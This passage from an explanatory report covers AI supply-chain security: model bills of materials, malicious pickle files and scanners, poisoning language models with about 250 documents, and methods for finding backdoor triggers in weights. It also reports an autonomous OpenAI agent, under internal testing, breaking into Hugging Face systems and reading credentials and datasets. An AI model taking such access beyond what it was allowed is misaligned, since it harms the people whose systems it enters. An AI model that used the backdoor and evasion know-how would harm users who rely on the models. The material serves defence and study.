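Bills of materials are less ambitious and much closer to everyday use. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. Both began with ordinary software and now cover models and datasets. An entry for Larkfield's model in CycloneDX might look like this, with made-up values and a shortened hash:

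```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "larkfield-letters",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3f92..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "calder-20b",
      "version": "2.1"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-generation",
      "architectureFamily": "transformer",
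      "datasets": [{ "ref": "hospital-letters" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The "ancestors" field names the model Larkfield started from, and the "datasets" field points to a separate entry for the letters. If someone discovered a backdoor in Calder's model, a hospital could search its records for "calder-20b" and find every product derived from it. The sample ancestor in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* also links to its own model card (a description of the model) and to a file on how its developer made it.

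SPDX has an *AI* profile for models and a *Dataset* profile for data, and both require a licence entry for every package. The details of training go into a single text field, *informationAboutTraining*, which SPDX defines as an explanation of the data, algorithms and techniques. A program can easily check that a licence entry is present, but it can't reliably tell whether a description of training is complete or true.

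Governments have begun to say what such lists should contain. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements for a dataset include its hash, licence, sensitivity and provenance (its sources, collection method and any cleaning or labelling).

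These elements add to the general ones for all software, which a larger group of agencies updated in July with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 list is voluntary, so Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that it can't serve as a minimum. Friedman led the US government's earlier work on software bills of materials. The two also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too vague for different companies to fill in consistently. They would start with a shorter list of names, versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. They think a dataset's origin, country and processing history are important but hard to standardise, since one dataset may combine sources from many countries.

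They also point out that a bill of materials shows what went into a system but not how it behaves at a given moment. A model that searches the web or calls other programs depends on material that nobody can list in advance.

### What publishers document in practice

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a public hub where nobody obliges publishers to document their models. Publishers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. This is fairly encouraging for provenance, although a completed training section may not identify the exact data.

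Documentation gets worse as developers build new models from existing ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to trace which ones descended from which. Model cards became shorter in later generations and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the original model's terms. The study covers only identifiable links between models, so models with no recorded parent may be even worse documented.

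Records for datasets have similar faults. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that widely used hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A tool that builds a bill of materials from a hosting site's pages would copy these errors into a machine-readable file. The file could meet SPDX's requirement for a licence entry while listing the wrong licence.

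### Unknown origins and trade secrets

The NIST profile asks developers to document which of their data have no known origin. Friedman and Leiserson similarly want the record to mark every gap as a "known unknown". They say a gap can occur because the producer doesn't have the information, or because a supplier has it and refuses to share it. Labeling these two cases differently would help. Larkfield can press Calder for information that Calder is withholding, or choose another model, but a contract can't recover the source of an anonymous web page.

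Friedman and Leiserson write that the developers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The developers have a reasonable case, since choosing and cleaning data is expensive and a full list would help competitors copy the work. They also have a less creditable motive, which is that a list could provide evidence for copyright lawsuits. Customers can't judge their exposure to a poisoned or unlawfully collected dataset without knowing whether the model was trained on it.

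As an interim step, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts or regulations require suppliers to keep an inventory and use it to answer questions, without handing it over. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of software components. A European company worried about privacy could then ask a supplier for a signed assurance about how it collected its data, or for an outside assessment, without the supplier having to reveal its sources. But customers would have to trust that the inventory exists and is adequate. Friedman and Leiserson would rely on contract law, penalties for false claims to the government and independent certification to keep suppliers honest. They expect full bills of materials to become compulsory eventually.

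Merkle trees could make the inventory harder to falsify. Calder could publish the signed root when it trained the model without revealing anything useful to a competitor. After an incident, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check the data against the root, so Calder could not remove an embarrassing dataset from its records unnoticed. The auditor would need access to the saved weights and a test like that of Choi and colleagues to find out whether Calder had omitted the dataset from the beginning.

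## Checking models and data received from others

When Larkfield downloads Calder's open-weight model, a valid signature shows that the files have not changed since Calder signed them, and origin records show how Calder says it made them. A model that passes both checks can still harm the people who run it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code supplied with a model from poisoning the weights. Malicious code runs on the user's computer, often when a program loads the model, and can steal passwords or files. Poisoned weights run no code of their own but make the model misbehave in circumstances an attacker has chosen, for example by giving a wrong dose whenever a letter mentions a particular drug.

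### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Most people build and run models in Python, whose standard format for saving an object to disk is pickle. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding the saved object. As *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains, Python runs the file's instructions in order and keeps the results on a stack. Most instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists, but some import a Python function by name and others call it with values from the file. Model libraries need these calls for legitimate tasks, such as turning stored bytes back into a grid of weights.

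By default, Python doesn't restrict which functions a pickle file may call. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs operating-system commands. The commands run with the permissions of whoever loads the model, before the model has processed any text. Programmers have had public warnings about this since 2011, and researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

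Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. Since the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program to run code. Independent auditors have examined safetensors and consider it secure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two other tools for saving and loading models.

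Safetensors has not replaced pickle. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file and about 21% had no other format. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle copy in place, and people who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings. Larkfield could easily download safe weights and get an unsafe file with them.

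### What scanners look for and what they miss

Most scanners for pickle files use a denylist of functions that a model should not need to call, and flag any file that calls one. A restricted loader instead uses an allowlist and calls only the functions on it. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has used such a loader by default since version 2.6.

Kellas and colleagues compared their own loader, PickleBall, with PyTorch's loader and two scanners on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to determine which functions a harmless model of that kind needs, and permits only those.

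| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a denylist | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for four kinds of system call | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Permits the functions that the model's library needs | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

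Five of the files that ModelScan missed called harmful functions that were not on its denylist. Three more loaded their harmful part from outside the file that the scanner read. The last had instructions after the point where the scanner stopped reading. ModelTracer missed so many because it doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Some of the 84 malicious models were synthetic, so the percentages don't show how much malware gets past the scanners on a real hub. But a denylist will always be incomplete, because Python has a huge number of functions and an attacker needs only one that the list omits.

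Allowlists stopped everything malicious in this test, but they also block many harmless models. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's loader would refuse. Some libraries, including the text-analysis library flair, respond by switching the protection off. Hugging Face's own scanner also puts a warning on a harmless flair model with over a million downloads. The model's users have to ignore the warning or read the library's source code to find out whether it matters.

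### How common malicious files are

Published counts of unsafe models differ widely. Protect AI, a security company, scans files for Hugging Face. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about one affected model for every 27 repositories.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a far lower figure, based on running the models and observing their behaviour. The researchers collected 40,162 Hugging Face repositories with PyTorch or Keras models, all last updated in 2025. They were able to analyse 77,974 models and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. Another runtime study, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), found four samples of real malware, which its authors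 reported to Hugging Face.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each group counts. A scanner can flag a file as "suspicious" merely because it imports an unusual function, as happened with the flair model, and a company that sells scanning has little reason to count narrowly. Running a model can instead miss attacks, because malware can stay inactive unless it detects a particular kind of machine. The lower figures are still the better guide to how often a download contains an actual attack. Such attacks are rare, but a busy company downloads models automatically and often, and one successful attack may be enough to give an intruder the company's passwords.

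### The files beside the weights

Some models need code that the standard libraries lack, which can include code for the tokenizer, and their publishers put it in the same folder as the weights. If the user sets the loading program to trust remote code, it runs these files, whatever the format of the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this way of running code. A user who needs such a model should read the code first and keep to the version they read, since the publisher could change it later.

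Configuration files need checking because a setting can name a file, a website or another repository from which the program then loads something. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) presents a tool that checks such settings. In 1,000 samples, it found two malicious configuration files and cleared 998 that simple rules had wrongly flagged. Rules that are wrong this often are useless in practice, so a checker has to judge what a setting does. Tokenizer settings and prompt templates need checking even when they run no code, because changing them can change the model's answers.

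Hugging Face shows scan results next to each file. Since October 2025, these have included results from VirusTotal, a service that collects the findings of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) says the results cover datasets as well as models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners, so people who download from other hubs have to do their own scanning.

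### Poisoning with 250 documents

Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data with examples that pair a trigger, such as a particular phrase, with the behaviour they want. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that this can happen during pre-training, during fine-tuning on instructions, or when people rate the model's answers.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and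 double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random words. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is:

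perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 documents perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers controlled about 0.1%, which for this model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Anyone with a few websites could publish 250 pages, but the pages would still have to pass the developer's filters and end up in the training data.

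The same pattern held for behaviour more worrying than gibberish. When the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, with a model that switched from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the largest models of 2026, which have far more than 13 billion parameters, or whether such a backdoor would survive everything a developer does to a model after pre-training.

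These numbers make it very hard to check a dataset by reading part of it. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus in the experiment held about 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents. Searching for odd phrases that recur in unrelated documents is more likely to work, since all the poisoned documents share the trigger. However, web text is full of harmless repeated phrases, and a trigger can also be a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Larkfield's 200,000 letters are easier to check because they are few enough to search thoroughly and Larkfield knows which hospital sent each one.

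### Searching the weights for a backdoor

File scanners can't find a backdoor of this kind because a poisoned model in safetensors format contains only numbers, just like a clean one. A signature doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since the publisher may have signed the model without knowing it was poisoned. The recipient has to study the model itself without knowing the trigger.

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger by exploiting a tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which often makes the model repeat fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests short strings from these fragments to find any that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. It needn't find the exact trigger, because part of it is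 often enough to set off the behaviour.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and recommends it as part of a wider defence.

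Triggers that are topics are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The paper reports a test of whether the poisoned examples would surface in text the model generated without a prompt. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

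In *ToxScreen*, the largest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method was to add each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to some 150 prompts and rank the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods, which adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour, never found the trigger.

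Even the 14 successes somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger among the candidates and knew which behaviour to look for. The method also fails on models that readily produce the unwanted behaviour. In one such model, 97% of random candidates produced it, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues note that a recipient might well reject such a model anyway. They conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

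A recipient who has a trusted earlier version of the model can look at what changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google. The planted backdoor made the model write code that contacted a different web address. For each weight matrix *W*, a script computes the change

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(original)

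and finds the main directions in which the change pushes the model's internal state. It then works out which words lie closest to those directions, adds a similar calculation for the model's last layer, and prints the most affected words on a single page. A language model reads the page, together with a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was for, and judges whether the model does anything else that matters for security.

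The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that revealed the backdoor, so its detections depended on those lines. But it found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that a common fine-tuning method adds to the original weights. It also missed all 12 models whose backdoor altered a single character of the address.

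A check that used fewer resources did at least as well. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six sample tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. With that list, the reviewing model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The hospitals could use this check on Larkfield's model because Calder's original is public, but Larkfield can't use it on Calder's model, which has no trusted earlier version.

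*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports the most striking success, with a test that calculates a score from the weights without running the model. The test's top-ranked word fragment was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the two models were small and old by 2026 standards, and Khilar also found ways to defeat the test.

Attackers may not need to poison training data to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters, Tanveer (2026) planted backdoors by editing a small number of weights after training. Even an accurate record of the training data would not reveal such an edit. Tanveer says his detection tools can help investigators decide which models to examine further, but can't certify a model as clean.

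False alarms also limit what a recipient can conclude from these tests. Suppose one in 1,000 fine-tuned models has a backdoor and a company screens them with Bulut's page of affected words. Of every 1,000 models, the test would flag about 22 clean ones and usually the one with the backdoor. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate. A pass is also only weak evidence that a model is clean, because nearly all these results come from backdoors that researchers planted without trying to evade the test being used.

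### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Many of these checks run on the hub, so they depend on its security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean.

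Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models, which it was testing internally, were responsible. Hugging Face published a detailed account on 27 July. According to that account, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. The intruder also read some records of search queries.

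Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and advised users to change their access tokens. Its analysts first tried using commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

The damage was small compared with what an intruder in that position might do. Hugging Face repositories that contain pickle files get more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. An intruder who could write to the model store could replace popular models for thousands of companies at once. The intruder might also be able to change the published hashes and scan results. Users could then detect a replaced model only with something from outside the hub, such as a hash they had recorded earlier or a publisher's signature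 made with a key kept elsewhere. Few publishers sign their models, so most users had to rely on Hugging Face's assurance that nobody had altered them.

### An order for the checks

Larkfield should start with checks that don't run anything from the download, because a malicious file can do its damage the first time a program opens it. For Calder's model, a sensible order would be:

1. Verify the signature against Calder's known identity and the expected version. This rules out changes made after Calder signed the files, including changes by someone who controls the hub.
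2. Read the origin records. They can rule out a parent model or dataset that Larkfield already knows to be bad, provided that Calder recorded it honestly.
3. List every file, keep the safetensors weights and delete any pickle copies. This rules out code hidden in the weight files, apart from code that exploits a bug in the loader.
4. Read any program code, configuration, tokenizer settings and templates, and refuse remote code unless the model needs it. This rules out the obvious ways for the other files to run commands or fetch something from outside.
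5. Scan everything that remains. This rules out malware that the scanner's authors already know how to recognise.
6. Load the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or patient data and has no internet connection, and watch what it does. This doesn't rule out malware that waits, but it limits the harm from anything the earlier checks missed.
7. Test the model on realistic letters and run a backdoor scanner. These tests rule out faults that appear in ordinary use and some simple backdoors with fixed triggers.

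The hospitals can follow the same order for Larkfield's finished model and add the comparison with Calder's original. For a dataset, Larkfield would replace the last step with a search for repeated phrases and implausible values, such as doses outside the normal range.

A well-hidden backdoor could pass all seven checks, so the hospitals should also limit what the model can do. If a doctor reads every letter before it goes out and the model has no access to other systems, a backdoor can do much less than it could in a model that sends letters by itself.

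## Who could steal weights, by what routes, and the five security levels

The checks on a downloaded model protect its integrity. The developer of a closed model also has to keep people from copying its weights, and how much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. A criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies is much easier to stop than an intelligence agency that will spend years targeting one company.

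The scale now used for such comparisons comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report sorts attackers into five classes, lists the routes they might take to the weights, and defines a security level to match each class.

### Five classes of attacker

The researchers call the classes operational capacities and number them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes the people, time and money behind one operation, and attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the lower classes can.

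| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
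| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets cover only the operation. An OC4 operation has about $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would be tight if the attackers also had to develop their tools. But a state can reuse tools it has already paid for, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the cost of building an attack from scratch.

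One country can belong to both of the top classes, OC4 and OC5. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore has to guess both how capable a state is and how badly it wants the model.

Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a ten-person gang, but may already have access to the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

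### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The researchers listed 38 routes for stealing weights, in nine categories. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that are not public. Most of the past cases did not involve AI.

| Category | Number of routes | A past case |
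| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Intruders got into the password company LastPass through a flaw in an employee's home software, more than two years after a fix came out |
| Misusing real passwords and keys | 4 | An attacker tricked his way into Uber's systems in 2022 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption devices it sold |
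| Going around the security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data in 2023 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Someone slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch in 2022 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA picked up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in the office below |
| Physical access | 7 | Intruders posing as cleaners bugged computers at a London bank |
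| Supply chain | 3 | Thieves reached the customer data of the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of data, enough to hold the weights of a two-terabyte model 19 times, through a setting that gave access to more files than it intended. No attacker had to defeat its defences. AI developers run a similar risk with forgotten copies of a model's weights, such as old training checkpoints or a file a researcher meant to keep for a day. A developer can protect its main copy very well and still have the weights stolen from one of these.

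A theft would usually combine several routes. An attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to enter the network, and then exploit a software flaw to reach the weights. Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, because an attacker who can't break the software can try to bribe an administrator.

### How the researchers scored the routes

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six in national security jobs in government. They asked how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed by each route, invited the experts to comment on draft scores, and then held workshops where they could debate in person. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND's full table has 190 scores, a few of which appear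 in the rows below. The last two rows show how many of the 38 routes reached a given score.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading leaked signals, such as a machine's radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
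| *Routes scored above 1* | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| *Routes scored 5* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

The largest jump is from OC2 to OC3, which adds 14 routes, partly because each score describes whichever member of the class is best at that route. The OC3 column therefore combines a gang's hacking skills with an insider's access, and few real attackers have both. Nine routes are open only to OC4 and OC5 (eight in the report's text), and a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

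The scores are for single attempts against an average technology company with only basic protection, and an attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. They therefore aren't the odds of a complete theft from a well-defended developer. Repeated attempts also raise the odds. If a state made ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

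The experts were surest about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed widely about spying, physical break-ins and supply chains, and about what leading states can do. Most agreed that nobody really knew about attacks specific to AI. They also agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Each score is roughly the middle of the opinions offered, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

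The researchers suspect the scores are, if anything, too low. Their list leaves out methods that nobody has discovered yet, and many of the national security experts said the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know about.

### SL1 to SL5

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker it should stop. It also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that its researchers estimate to be the minimum for reaching that level. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

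| Level | What the system should do | What separates it from the level below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs (OC1) | Relies on standard security products and cloud services |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Applies good basic practice everywhere, leaving no gaps |
| SL3 | Likely stop criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Assumes that the attacker may already be inside or know of an undiscovered flaw |
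| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Stops trusting software alone and builds critical protections into hardware |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by those powers (OC5) | Puts security ahead of keeping the service running, and needs equipment that nobody had developed in 2024 |

SL5 is defined more tentatively than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 the researchers considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it.

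The benchmarks refer to two of the frameworks for securing ordinary software. Following NIST's SSDF is one item at SL2, and SL4 requires SLSA Level 3 for all software that the developer uses. A developer that followed the SSDF perfectly would therefore have completed only one part of SL2. That level doesn't count insiders as a threat, although the researchers call them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

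All of this rests on expert judgement. To set the benchmarks, the researchers first assigned each measure against a given route to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. They then adjusted the lists over several rounds of comments. Nobody has tested the benchmarks by building a system to each one and having real attackers of the matching class attack it. Full testing would be difficult because, although a company can hire testers to imitate a criminal gang, it can't hire 1,000 people with a state's secret tools.

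The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed almost irreconcilably about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. "SL2" is therefore a fairly solid description of a company's security, while "SL4" is closer to an informed guess about what would work against attackers whose methods are mostly secret.

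### What has leaked so far

Weights have leaked at least twice. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon put them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, since people outside the company already had the files. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently.

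The latest confirmed case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. The Taiwanese news site yam News (2026) reports that Fireworks found someone misusing internal credentials on 6 October and at first detected no access to customers' models. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at its cloud supplier to enter its development machines. The company confirmed on 10 November that intruders had reached some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

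Incomplete weights normally won't run. But if a customer had fine-tuned an open-weight model, a thief might be able to fill the gaps from the public original. The attackers may not have been after the weights, because the report links the attack to criminals who resell access to other people's models.

Other incidents exposed a model or a company's secrets without any sign that weights were stolen. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The Next Web reports that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The forum members could use the model much as an approved customer could,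 but they did not have a copy of its weights.

The clearest recent insider case is at OpenAI, which found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A court has ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The charge is unproven, and prosecutors don't explain in the complaint what he meant to do with the recordings.

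None of these is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's complete weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. Most state-level hacking groups also operate for years before anyone discovers them.

### Distillation

An attacker can also copy much of a model's ability without touching the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. If the developer can see the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word, the student learns to match them by reducing

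*L* = Σ *p*(*v*) · log( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for word *v* and *q*(*v*) is the student's. The loss *L* is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 25%, the student learns about both. Commercial services often return only the text, so the student sees just the word that the teacher chose. The developer can still train on that text in the usual way but needs more of it.

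In a related attack, model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but a complete large model has far more numbers to recover. In 2024, RAND gave distillation low scores (2 for OC3 and OC4, 3 for OC5) and marked both attacks as likely to change quickly.

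It is hard to measure how much ability distillation transfers, because the developers who use it also improve their models in other ways. The student learns only from the answers it sees, so it may miss abilities that nobody prompted the teacher to show. The distiller also needs a capable student and the computing power to train it. A record of the teacher's reasoning is more useful than a bare answer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI system that might have made such records cheaper to exploit.

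In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets. The accused include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

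*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They have a point, since developers everywhere distil models and the practice is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of service. Three sources in the report, none of them neutral, differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed US official considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

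If the accusation is even partly right, the low 2024 scores understate how useful distillation is to a company with ordinary customer accounts. A developer could then lose much of its lead even if it guarded its weights perfectly.

### Know-how

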